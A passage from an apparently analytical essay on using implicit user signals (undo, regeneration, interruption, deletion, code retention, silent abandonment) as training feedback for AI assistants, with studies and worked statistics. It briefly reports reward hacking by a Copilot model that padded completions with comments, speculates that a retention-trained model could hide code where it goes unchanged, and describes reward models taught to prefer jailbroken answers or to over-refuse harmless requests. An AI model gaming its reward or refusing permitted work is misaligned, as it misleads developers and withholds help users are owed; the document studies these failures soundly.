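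Undo also misses some kinds of problem almost entirely. Akers and colleagues compared the Photoshop results with a conventional usability test, in which 24 other people thought aloud while a professional moderator watched. The conventional test was much better at finding cases where people couldn't locate a feature. It also found three problems with choosing an overall strategy, while undo found none, although three is too few to prove much. Someone who doesn't know that a better tool exists has no reason to undo anything, and neither does a manager who sends a well-written email without realizing she should have telephoned. Feedback based on undos could therefore easily favor an assistant that carries out a poor plan well.

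### Regeneration

There is little evidence on why people regenerate answers. A developer would want to know how many clicks come from dissatisfaction, from wanting variety, and from a refusal or technical failure. Each available study covers part of this breakdown, but none measures all of it.

After a user regenerated a response, ChatGPT used to display a question about whether the new one was better, the same or worse. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that 63% had answered this question at some point. Of those, 47% said they did so at least half of the times they regenerated. An answer records how the user compared the two responses, which the click alone does not, so it makes a much better preference pair.

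However, the survey didn't ask why people had regenerated. Cooper and Zafiroglu also sought people who had given feedback, and they say their sample doesn't represent ChatGPT users in general. The 63% is therefore probably too high for ordinary users, and people who answer such questions may regenerate for different reasons from people who ignore them.

In *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked people to go through their recent chats, pick out the answers that had disappointed them, and explain what they did next. After filtering, they had 377 disappointing GPT-3.5 answers reported by 94 users.

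| What users did after a disappointing answer | Share of reactions |
|---|---|
| Spelled out what they wanted | 38.4% |
| Nothing to fix it | 34.4% |
| Pointed out or corrected an error | 15.3% |
| Repeated the request or asked for another answer | 9.4% |
| Changed the task | 2.5% |

Repeating the request, the closest equivalent here to pressing regenerate, was uncommon. Users rated its effectiveness only 4.0 out of 10, compared with 6.0 for spelling out what they wanted. They had to type the request again rather than click a button, so people may regenerate more often than they retype. But if they regenerate about as rarely, a log of regenerations contains only a small part of users' dissatisfaction.

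It would also contain more of some people's dissatisfaction than others'. Users who knew little about language models repeated the request in 14.5% of their reactions, compared with 6.1% for those who knew more. The second group was three times as likely to point out an error. A developer who trained only on repeated requests would therefore give extra weight to the tastes of less experienced users, while one who trained only on typed corrections would do the opposite. (Corrections at least come with an explanation, although Liu and colleagues call them a noisy signal for learning too.)

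Kim and colleagues measured how often disappointed users repeat a request. Developers reading a log need to know how often a repeated request comes from a disappointed user. They can't estimate this from the study because it collected only disappointing answers, which excluded cases such as a user regenerating a good answer out of curiosity.

It can be hard to tell whether a user who repeats a request is dissatisfied or just wants more. In an example from *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a user asks for 20 themes for a children's summer camp, then for 20 more that are creative, then writes "give me 20 more". The paper classifies the last message as another attempt at the same request without feedback, but the user may have liked the second list and wanted a longer one. In another example, a user repeats a request for wallpaper prompts and adds the word "Best", which does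 sound dissatisfied. A click on the regenerate button lacks even that small clue because it includes no text from the user.

Refusals and technical failures should be easier to separate. The log normally contains the text of a refusal, and a server failure produces an error, so a program can sort both out before training. However, Kim and colleagues found that users often just gave up after a refusal, so refusals would be underrepresented among regenerations. The study excluded complaints about error messages, so it provides no estimate for those. A developer can probably separate the remaining causes, dissatisfaction and curiosity, only by asking some of the users.

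### Interruption

There is more evidence about interruption, at least for programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 500,000 user interruptions of Claude Code. A Claude model read each interruption in context, recorded the apparent reason, and grouped similar reasons.

| Why the user interrupted | Share | Does it suggest a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Sometimes |
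| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% | Often, but perhaps not in the content |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | No |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | No |
| To change the requirements | 5% | No |

The last three rows add up to 19%, so roughly a fifth of the interruptions were false alarms, judging only by users' apparent reasons. The true share could be much higher, because the largest group mixes corrections of Claude's mistakes with information the user had forgotten to give, and the listed groups cover only 68% of interruptions. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from checking the sessions by hand, so these figures depend on a model's interpretation of why users interrupted, which is weaker evidence than the explanations Akers and colleagues collected.

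Anthropic also found that people interrupt more as they gain experience. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that the two groups supervise Claude differently. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, so new users can refuse an action without interrupting. Experienced users more often let it run without asking, in over 40% of sessions compared with about 20% for newer users, and step in when something needs redirecting. Anthropic adds that experienced users may also give it harder tasks.

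The overall interruption rate can rise just because experienced users account for more of the turns. If their share grew from a quarter to three quarters over a year, the rates above would raise the overall rate from 6% to 8% with no change in the model. A developer who took this as a drop in quality and trained the model to bring the rate back down would be trying to fix a problem the model didn't have.

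The rate can also fall for good reasons. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes the fall reassuring, because fewer interventions alone could mean that staff had stopped paying attention.

Users also have to be watching to interrupt. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest ran for more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a programming agent for that long. Users are probably more likely to interrupt after a mistake in the first minute of a turn than after the same mistake half an hour in.

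### Deletion

Even less research exists on why people delete chatbot conversations, so the best available guide is research on deleted social media posts. *Tweets Are Forever* (Almuhimedi, Wilson and colleagues, 2013) examined 1.6 million tweets that 292,000 people deleted in one week. Deleted tweets differed from other tweets in some ways, such as their emotional vocabulary, but were similar in others. People deleted some tweets for mundane reasons, such as to repost them without a typo.

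Other deletions come from regret. Wang, Norcie and colleagues (2011) studied 569 American Facebook users in *"I regretted the minute I pressed share"*. People regretted posts written while angry or drunk, and posts that reached unintended readers. Sleeper and colleagues (2013) surveyed 1,221 Twitter users and found that people were slower to notice and repair a regretted tweet than something they regretted saying in person. If that also applies to conversations with assistants, regret could set in long after the answer that caused it.

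Typos and privacy look like poor reasons to penalize an assistant, and penalizing it when users delete for privacy could do harm. A chatbot conversation normally has no audience, so a user is more likely to delete it to hide it from a partner or an employer, or to tidy up a long list. Someone might ask about a frightening symptom, get an excellent answer, and delete the conversation because other people use the same computer. If the developer labels deleted conversations as bad, excellent answers like this one will be labeled bad because the subject is private. Deletion also removes the whole conversation, so it doesn't show which answer was at fault.

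### How many undos mark a bad output?

Most people would guess that if users are far more likely to undo bad outputs than good ones, most undos must mark bad outputs. This is often wrong. Suppose 10% of an assistant's outputs are bad, and users undo half of the bad ones and a tenth of the good ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{undo}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.05}{0.14} \approx 0.36$$

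Out of 100 outputs, users undo 5 of the 10 bad ones and 9 of the 90 good ones. Users are five times as likely to undo a bad output as a good one, but only 36% of undos involve bad outputs. This is because good outputs are much more common, and users undo some of them by mistake, out of curiosity, or because their plans changed.

An undone output is more than three times as likely to be bad as a randomly chosen one. But the share of undos that mark a bad output depends heavily on how many outputs are bad overall. If 40% of outputs are bad, 77% of undos mark a bad one, compared with only 9% if 2% of outputs are bad. So a reversal signal that worked well for a weak model may become mostly false alarms as the model improves, unless users also stop undoing good outputs. This may partly explain why undo performed so well in SketchUp, where many participants were beginners struggling with the program.

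### Random error and bias

A signal with many false alarms can still be useful, because training uses thousands or millions of labels and random errors tend to cancel out. False alarms matter mainly when they are more common for some kinds of output than for others.

Suppose the assistant can write in two styles. In style A 10% of outputs are bad, and in style B only 5% are, so the developer would like training to favor style B. With the same undo rates as before, the share of outputs that users undo is

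$$u = 0.5\,b + 0.1\,(1 - b) = 0.1 + 0.4\,b$$

where $b$ is the share that is bad. Users therefore undo 14% of outputs in style A and 12% in style B. The false alarms have shrunk a gap of 5 percentage points to 2, but style B still comes out ahead. With 100 outputs in each style, a gap of 2 points is lost in the noise, because the standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) is almost 5 points. With 10,000 outputs in each style it falls to about half a point, and the developer can be confident that style B is better.

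Now suppose style B is more playful, and people enjoy asking for another version. They undo 15% of its good outputs instead of 10%. Its undo rate becomes

$$0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.15 \times 0.95 = 0.1675$$

or about 17%, compared with 14% for style A. The better style now looks worse, and collecting more data makes things worse still. With 100 outputs in each style, the developer has about a one in four chance of seeing fewer undos for style B and choosing correctly by luck. With 10,000, that chance practically disappears. The large dataset gives a precise estimate of the undo rate, which is the wrong thing to estimate.

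All the signals in this section have biases of this kind. Open requests invite exploration, experienced programmers interrupt more, and people delete what is private. The way an answer is delivered may matter too. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) studied a site where visitors vote between chatbot answers. The site sometimes served a stored copy of an earlier answer instead of a fresh one, and the stored copies did about 24 percentage points worse in the voting. The same text had once been served as a fresh answer, so the penalty may come from the delivery rather than the content. Stored copies had no detectable effect on whether visitors asked a second question, which suggests that a bias in one signal needn't appear in another.

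A developer can reduce known biases by comparing only similar cases, such as answers to the same type of request from users with similar experience. This doesn't help with biases that nobody has thought of. To find those, someone has to judge a sample of outputs without relying on the reversals.

### Wikipedia's reverts

Wikipedia's edit history provided a training signal of this kind long before anyone trained chatbots on undo clicks. Almost anyone can edit an article, and any editor can revert somebody else's edit, so the history records whether each edit was reverted. Volunteers who patrol for vandalism can't read everything, and a model trained on those records can help them decide what to check first. Wikipedia's machine-learning service, ORES, offered models that predicted whether an edit would be reverted.

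But editors revert for many reasons besides damage, such as disagreeing about what belongs in an article or enforcing a rule that the other person has never heard of. The service also offered models trained on human judgements, as Halfaker and Geiger describe in *ORES* (2020). Volunteers read a sample of edits and judged separately whether each one damaged the article and whether the editor meant well. A newcomer who breaks a table while trying to update it has damaged the page in good faith. A patroller who knows this can repair the table and explain the mistake instead of treating the newcomer as a vandal.

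*The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2013) linked Wikipedia's loss of new editors to its quality controls, including the automated tools that helped people reject edits. Well-meaning newcomers were having more of their work rejected, and those whose work was rejected were less likely to stay. A model trained on reverts would learn from these rejections and direct patrollers towards more newcomers.

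A model trained on human judgements can still be biased. Edits from people without accounts are more often damaging, so a model that uses account status as an input can give a good anonymous edit a higher damage score than the identical edit from an established editor. This can happen even if every label is correct, because the score depends partly on how often edits from each group are damaging.

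The scores also change what people revert. In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker compared edits just above and below the thresholds at which Wikipedia flags an edit as suspicious. Flagged edits were reverted more often, and the effect was larger for established editors, whose mistakes patrollers might otherwise have overlooked. In that respect flagging may have made patrolling fairer. But once patrollers can see a model's flags, their reverts are no longer independent evidence about the edits, and a new model trained on those reverts would partly learn to reproduce the old model's flags.

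## What it means when a user keeps the output

A kept output is weak evidence of quality, especially when users don't check carefully. By the threshold rule, keeping an output shows only that any loss the user noticed was smaller than the trouble of undoing it. People also keep work they never checked, and many who dislike an answer leave without undoing it. This matters for training methods such as KTO, which need examples of good output, because kept outputs are the obvious source of them.

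### Acceptance and retention at GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. The simplest measure of its success is the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that programmers accept. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimized Copilot for the highest acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. For example, a suggestion that only closes a bracket is nearly always right but saves almost no work.

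GitHub still tracks the acceptance rate, but it now also optimizes for accepted-and-retained characters, the text that programmers accept and then leave in their code. Suppose one model makes 100 suggestions of 10 characters each. Programmers accept 40 and later delete 10% of that text, so 360 characters remain. A second model makes 100 suggestions of 80 characters each. Programmers accept only 25 and later delete 40% of that text, but 1,200 characters remain. The second model contributes more than three times as much retained code despite its lower acceptance rate.

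Counting the characters a user keeps creates an incentive to write more of them. GitHub reports that an early version of its model, trained with reinforcement learning, favored longer completions and added too many comments, which are notes in the code that the computer ignores. GitHub calls this reward hacking and added guardrails that penalize unnecessary comments. The company doesn't say which part of the reward caused the padding, so it may not have been the count of retained characters. But that count wouldn't have prevented the padding either, because useless comments don't break anything and many programmers will leave them in.

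Programmers accepted and kept 20% more characters from the newer model, and its acceptance rate was 12% higher. GitHub also checks whether the suggested code builds and passes tests, has a separate language model score it, and asks its own developers to compare models in their daily work. The tests are particularly useful because they can catch faults that a programmer accepted without noticing.

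### How much agent-written code people keep

Copilot's completions are short enough for users to read before accepting them. A coding agent can change dozens of files while the user does something else, so the user may check its work much less before keeping it. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from more than 700 public code repositories. The programmers had installed Entire, which logs these sessions and links them to commits (sets of changes saved in Git). About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code.

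Baumann and colleagues replayed every edit in order, marked which lines the agents had written, and compared the result with what the user committed. Of the lines that agents wrote, 59.4% survived into a commit. Users deleted about 30%, and the agents overwrote about 8%. The researchers checked 100 of the deletions by hand and found that 92 had not reappeared in the commit in any form, so users had mostly discarded the code rather than moved it.

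The 59.4% figure counts lines that agents overwrote themselves as not kept. Excluding those lines, users kept 65.4%. The second figure is probably better for a developer who wants to learn what users think, because when an agent replaces its own first draft, the user hasn't given any feedback.

The lower figure had been 44.3% in the dataset's first release, in April 2026. Better models may explain some of the increase by September, but the mix of data changed too. The number of repositories more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

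Code survival also misses many objections users make during a session. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and in another 45.7% they corrected a misunderstanding, rejected the work or reported that it was broken. A developer who labeled every uninterrupted turn as good would therefore give that label to many turns that users complained about.

The pushback figure is less certain than the interruption figure. It includes users who changed their requirements, which may not reflect a fault in the agent's work. The labels were also assigned by a language model, which agreed with people on whether a message was pushback 79% of the time in a check of 100 messages. Even if the true rate were half the reported rate, pushback would still be about five times as common as interruption.

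Users sometimes object before there is any code to keep or delete. Claude Code can write a plan before it starts work. The step that ends planning makes up only 0.1% of agent actions, but it was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions. A user who stops the agent there may have rejected the entire plan, and a measure of surviving code would not record that.

### Keeping more while checking less

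Baumann and colleagues grouped the sessions by who wrote the code that users committed. They use the popular term "vibe coding" for sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of that code.

| Type of session | Share of sessions | Agent-written lines that survived | Security flaws introduced per 1,000 committed lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 25.0% | Not applicable | 0.12 |
| Collaborative | 33.9% | 55.9% | 0.15 |
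| Vibe coding | 41.1% | 65.0% | 0.47 |

The vibe-coding sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many security flaws per line as the human-only sessions, and about 3.2 times as many as the collaborative ones. We would expect the vibe-coding sessions to contain the better agent code if keeping code were good evidence of its quality. The researchers counted the flaws by comparing each project before and after a commit using Semgrep, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns.

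Baumann and colleagues caution that users may have kept more vibe-coded lines because the agent's work suited them better or because they checked it less. Retention alone can't separate these explanations. Let $f$ be the share of an agent's lines that are faulty, and $s$ the chance that the user notices and removes a faulty line. If users never remove good lines, then

$$\text{share kept} = 1 - sf, \qquad \text{share of kept lines that are faulty} = \frac{f(1-s)}{1-sf}$$

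Suppose 10% of one agent's lines are faulty and its user catches 80% of them. The user keeps 92 lines out of 100, and two of those are faulty. Another agent writes 20% faulty lines, but its user catches only 25% of them. That user keeps 95 lines, and 15 are faulty. The worse agent has the higher retention rate, even though the code its user keeps has about seven times as many faults per line.

Lower scrutiny may not be the whole explanation in SWE-chat. Users pushed back about as often when vibe coding as in other sessions, so they weren't accepting everything passively. But they may have been testing the program without reading the code, and someone can see that a button doesn't work without noticing that the program handles file paths insecurely. People may also vibe-code different kinds of projects, such as quick prototypes, where they care less about security. The comparison can't establish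 how much each of these factors matters, but it shows that users can keep more code without that code being safer.

A quick merge is also poor evidence that anyone checked an agent's code. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) examined pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, that aimed to make software run faster. Projects merged 57% of the agents' proposals and 65% of the human ones. The median time to merge was less than two minutes (0.03 hours) for the agents' merged proposals and 2.65 hours for the human ones. Some programmers will have read the agent's code before they opened the pull request, but two minutes is hardly enough to review a substantial change.

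### Code after the merge

A longer observation window gives people more time to find faults, but also more time to change code for reasons unrelated to quality. Studies that follow merged code conflict on whether agent code lasts longer than human code, about as long, or not as long.

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) investigated how much findings about code survival depend on the method. They followed 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 open-source repositories, tracking each line for at least five months. Their earlier study of the same lines, *Will It Survive?* (2026), compared agent code with human code in the same repository. Agent code lasted longer when every pull request counted equally, but there was no significant difference when every line counted equally.

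In the new study, Rahman and colleagues report their results as hazard ratios. A hazard ratio compares how likely agent lines and human lines are to be modified at any given moment, if nobody has modified them yet. A ratio of 1.5 means agent lines are 50% more likely to be modified, and a ratio of 0.8 means 20% less likely. The researchers ran 88 analyses, varying how they tracked lines, what they counted as a modification, how they weighted each pull request, and whether they compared code across repositories or only within them.

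Half of the analyses concerned Devin, an agent that programmers typically give whole tasks. Of the 22 that compared Devin's code with human code across all repositories, 15 found that people modified Devin's code sooner, but that count treated every line as independent evidence. It fell to 3 when Rahman and colleagues clustered the standard errors by repository.

Clustering matters because lines in the same repository aren't independent. If a team reorganizes its project, a single commit might change thousands of lines, and treating them as thousands of separate judgements makes the result look far more certain than it is. In the main line-by-line comparison, Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.88 to 0.91 when lines were treated as independent, and from 0.43 to 1.89 with clustering. The second interval is consistent with Devin's code being modified less than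 half as often as human code, or almost twice as often. Rahman and colleagues also shuffled the pull requests' authorship labels and found that three "modified sooner" results were no more than chance would produce.

The estimate itself also depends on what the researchers counted.

| What counts in the comparison across repositories | Devin's hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Every line equally | 0.90 |
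| Every pull request equally | 1.19 |
| Every block of consecutive lines equally | 1.56 |
| Every line equally, with at least eight months of follow-up | 1.70 |

A single pull request accounts for much of this variation. It contained 41.7% of all Devin's lines, and people modified only 4.8% of those lines. It dominates the result in a count of lines, but requiring eight months of follow-up removes it from the data.

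In comparisons within the same repository, none of the 22 analyses for Devin showed a difference between how long its code and human code lasted. This doesn't establish that they last equally long, because only 31 repositories contained both and the main comparison could reliably detect only a very large effect (a hazard ratio below 0.32 or above 3.13). For agents that programmers supervise more closely, people kept the code longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses and modified it sooner in one. Copilot accounted for most of the difference.

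Even a reliable finding that code lasts longer wouldn't show that it is better. After correcting for classification errors, Rahman and colleagues estimate that only about a quarter of the commits that modified code fixed a defect, for both agent and human code. The others mostly added features or improved code that already worked. Results also differ between projects. In one repository, people modified 17% of the supervised agents' lines and 93% of the human-written ones, while in another they modified 73% and 1%, respectively. A model that learned to maximize retention might do so partly by putting code where people are unlikely to change it.

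A developer who still wants to use retention has to track each line as it moves within the file. Some tools only check whether the same text is still at the same line number, so adding a line near the top of a file can make everything below it look modified. In a manual check, a tracker of this kind was right in only 36% of the cases where it reported a modification, while one that followed each line as it moved was right in 99%. Most of the apparent reversals found with the first method would therefore be false alarms.

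### Users who leave without a signal

Code stays somewhere that a developer can inspect it, but a user may read a chat answer, decide that it's useless and close the window. In Kim and colleagues' survey, users did nothing to fix about a third of the answers that disappointed them, which suggests that this is common.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, looked for assistant failures in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT chats from 2023 and 2024. Language models marked events in each conversation, such as a user expressing frustration, and Claude Opus 4.6 used those marks to judge whether the assistant had failed. Claude found some kind of failure in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. 12% of the failures were visible, and 9% were mixed.

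There were about 49,400 invisible failures and 37,400 conversations without a failure. If users raised no objection in any of them, a developer who treated silence as approval would label all 86,800 as good and mislabel roughly 57% of them. This estimate depends on one model's judgement of what counts as a failure. The most common type of invisible failure was an abrupt, unexplained ending, and some of those users may have left because they had what they needed.

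Potts and Sudhof had four newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic answer the requests from 2,000 single-message conversations again. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to less than 10%. Treating silence as approval would therefore produce far fewer wrong labels today, though the remaining errors would still tend to be on failures that users overlook.

Potts and Sudhof also found that most of the remaining failures were invisible, but this is much weaker evidence about how users behave, because no user saw the new answers and a conversation that ends after one answer has no later message in which someone could complain. The original data are more informative. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at conversations with several user messages, the invisible share of failures fell from 79% to 50%, so silence is less common, but still frequent, when people have another chance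 to speak.

How much a user's silence means also depends on the task. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often run the code and are used to reporting errors. Answers that missed the user's goal, but that neither the user nor the assistant flagged, were more closely associated with creative writing. A developer who treats all silence alike would probably overestimate the quality of stories more than the quality of code.

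SWE-chat also misses silent users. If a programmer abandons everything the agent produced, there is no commit and the session never enters the dataset. Baumann and colleagues calculated how much this could change their average success score, which was 73.2 out of 100, based on a language model's rating of each session. If the missing sessions made up 10% of the total and each scored zero, the average would fall to 65.9. At 20% it would fall to 58.6, and at 30% to 51.2.

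Nobody knows which of these percentages is closest to the truth, and some abandoned sessions may have helped the user a little. The same problem affects the retention rate. If 20% of all the lines that agents wrote were in abandoned sessions that the rate leaves out, and users kept none of them, the share of surviving code would fall from 59.4% to about 48%.

### Deleted conversations

Deleted conversations are often missing from training data too, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have different rules about them.

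Anthropic promises not to train future models on deleted chats. According to its *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a deleted chat from its storage systems within 30 days, but the chat remains in training runs already in progress and in models already trained. For users who allow training, Anthropic may otherwise keep de-identified data for up to five years. It also keeps data associated with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for five years.

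Users can instead keep their chats and turn off the training setting. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting*, this stops Anthropic from using new or previously stored chats in future training runs. If its safety classifiers flag a conversation, Anthropic may still use it to improve its internal safety models.

Deleting a chat doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will have no copy to train on, because its 30-day rule covers storage and exempts chats the company has already separated from the account. Opting out of training applies only to new conversations. OpenAI doesn't train on conversations in Temporary Chat.

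Google (2026) lets Gemini users delete their activity and choose whether Google uses it to improve its AI, but these settings don't stop Google from turning chats into anonymized data to improve its services. Notebookcheck quotes Google's rule that it keeps chats seen by human reviewers for up to three years, even after the user deletes their activity. Google (2025) explained in an earlier version of the page that this is because it stores reviewed chats separately from the user's account.

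These rules make the remaining data unrepresentative in ways that a developer can't easily measure. If people mostly delete bad answers, the remaining conversations will make the assistant look better than it is. If they mostly delete conversations about private subjects, the data will contain too few answers about health or money, good or bad. Timing also matters, because under Anthropic's rule, deleting a chat keeps it out of a training run only if the user does so before the run starts.

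### Why weighting can't always fill the gaps

Statisticians have a standard remedy for unrepresentative data, called inverse propensity weighting. A propensity is the probability that an example appears in the data. If only one in ten similar users gives feedback, each one who does counts as ten. The estimated share of outputs that users liked is

$$\hat q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{o_i\,y_i}{p(x_i)}$$

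where $n$ is the number of outputs, $o_i$ is 1 if the developer learns the user's opinion of output $i$ and 0 if not, $y_i$ is 1 if the user liked it, and $p(x_i)$ is the propensity for that type of request.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers about code and 100 about health. Users like 80 of the coding answers and 50 of the health answers, or 65% overall. Half of the coding users give feedback, but only a tenth of the health users do. The developer sees 40 positive opinions out of 50 about code and 5 out of 10 about health. Without weighting, the developer would estimate that users liked 75% of the answers (45 out of 60). With weighting, each coding opinion counts twice and each health opinion counts ten times, which gives 80 plus 50 liked answers out of 200, the correct 65%.

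The method works here because satisfied and dissatisfied health users are equally likely to respond. Now suppose that 16% of the satisfied ones respond and only 4% of the dissatisfied ones. The developer still hears from 10 health users out of 100, but 8 of them are positive. Weighting turns those 8 into 80, and the overall estimate becomes 80%. The unweighted estimate is also 80%, so the correction has achieved nothing. For any one type of request, the expected estimate is

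$$P(y=1 \mid x)\times\frac{P(o=1 \mid y=1,x)}{P(o=1 \mid x)}$$

The fraction should equal 1. For the health answers it is 0.16 divided by 0.10, or 1.6, which inflates the true 50% to 80%. The developer can't calculate this fraction from the log, because the log doesn't contain the opinions of the people who stayed silent. The response rate is 10% in both versions of the example, so the developer can't use it to detect that the correction has failed.

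Reversal signals are useful only because dissatisfied users are more likely to act than satisfied ones, so whether a user stays silent will almost always depend on the opinion the developer is trying to estimate. Weighting can't recover a group that never appears in the data. Reweighting the logged sessions in SWE-chat can't show what happened in the abandoned ones, and the same is true of conversations that users deleted before training.

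Wang and colleagues tested weighting on three public collections of rated answers. They hid many of the ratings, so that the chance of a rating staying visible depended on whether the answer was truly good, and trained reward models on the rest. The table shows how well each model's predictions matched the true ratings, measured by $R^2$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

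| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat silence as dislike | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Weighting made the predictions worse on HelpSteer, hardly changed them on UltraFeedback, and helped slightly on PKU-SafeRLHF. One possible reason is that users' opinions affected whether they gave feedback. Another is that the weighted version treated silent users as dissatisfied. Wang and colleagues' method allows for silent users who liked the answer, and it did much better on all three datasets. Its advantage over treating silence as dislike was largest when few satisfied users gave feedback. But the researchers chose how users fell silent in this simulation, and real users may do so in ways the method doesn't account for.

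Another approach is to learn more about the people who say nothing. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 online workers and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking as they read chatbots' answers. Adding this information raised a reward model's accuracy at predicting their preferences from 55% to 64%, but the model was still wrong more than a third of the time. Few people would want an assistant to watch their eyes. Tracking mouse movements is less intrusive, although users might reasonably object to that too if they knew a developer was doing it.

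## Whether models improve when trained on user corrections

Training on corrections that users type in chat can improve a model, but most measured gains are modest, and it is often unclear how much of the improvement comes from the corrections. Many experiments also use a stronger model to write better answers, or a separately trained reward model to filter them, and either can improve an assistant without user feedback. Researchers have concentrated on typed messages partly because large public collections of chats include them but don't record undo clicks.

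### What a typed correction adds to a click

An undo click shows at most that something was wrong, while a typed correction may also explain what to change. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls these two kinds of information evaluative and directive signals. A user who repeats a request gives only an evaluative signal, but "you should have checked the file first" contains both. After a typed correction, someone still has to write the better version, which an edit already contains.

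Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much the extra detail helps. They had a language model plant errors in good answers to 500 difficult requests, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential step. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then tried to improve the answers, with or without a simulated user's feedback. The table shows how many percentage points the feedback added to the share of errors the models repaired.

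| What the simulated user wrote | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| How to fix the error | 9 | 32 |
| What the problem was | 6 | 17 |
| Only that the answer was wrong | 3 | 10 |

A bare complaint gave about a third of the benefit of a full correction. An undo click would probably help less, because the answers that drew complaints all contained an error, while users sometimes undo answers that have no error.

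### Finding feedback in chat logs

Developers usually collect feedback from users' messages by having a language model read each message after the first, decide whether it reacts to the previous answer, and classify it if so. Liu and colleagues, for example, distinguish four kinds of complaint. Their data came from WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their conversations, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, from a site where people compare chatbots. LMSYS users were often testing the models, so their requests include more odd cases and ill-defined tasks.

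Liu and colleagues hand-labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS. More than half of these messages contained feedback, very little of it positive. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS, 43 of the 74 second messages did, but the rate is probably lower in the dataset as a whole, because these conversations came from an earlier study that had selected them for containing feedback.

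Other estimates for WildChat are much lower. In *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a language model classified 17% of 10,000 follow-up messages as negative feedback, 1% as positive feedback, and 82% as containing no explicit feedback. The figures in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* imply that about 38% of follow-ups contain feedback. Much of the gap is probably due to different definitions, since Liu and colleagues count a request for missing information as negative feedback. The sample of 34 conversations is also small.

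Automatic detection of feedback can be poor. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on their hand-labeled conversations, only 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it found only 36% of the messages that did. Newer models may be better. Peng and colleagues used one, gpt-oss-120b, and reported high accuracy on the positive and negative messages in a small manual check.

Training on user feedback can reinforce bad behavior even when the feedback is correctly identified. In both of Liu and colleagues' datasets, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random requests. Some came from users who were trying to get around the model's safety rules and praised it when it complied. In LMSYS, requests that drew praise or complaints also scored slightly lower for quality, which includes how specific and demanding a request is. But in WildChat, praised requests had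 the highest quality, and those that drew complaints were about average. The link between request quality and feedback therefore seems to depend on who is using the assistant.

Users also complain about correct refusals, and a small number of these complaints can teach a reward model to prefer harmful answers. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on about 186,000 reactions, after finding and correcting 572 in which a user had complained about a justified refusal. The smaller version of their model then preferred the correct refusal to a harmful answer in 90% of test cases, compared with 29% without the correction. Developers might overlook this problem because refusals made up less than 3% of the answers that Liu and colleagues sampled and were no more common among answers that drew complaints.

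However, the correction made the model favor refusals too often. Its accuracy on harmless requests, where the right choice is a helpful answer over a refusal, fell from 97% to 72%. About 0.3% of the labels were enough to cause both changes.

### Mixed results from training

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint helps, beyond the fact that the user complained. They had GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most of the models in the logs, write new answers to old requests. Sometimes it saw only the request, and sometimes also the old answer and the user's complaint. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate 20,000 of the new answers. For comparison, they also used KTO to train directly on praised and criticized answers.

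They tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and on 500 longer and harder requests from WildBench. GPT-4 scored the answers. These are the results for training on WildChat:

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praised and criticized answers (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
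| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
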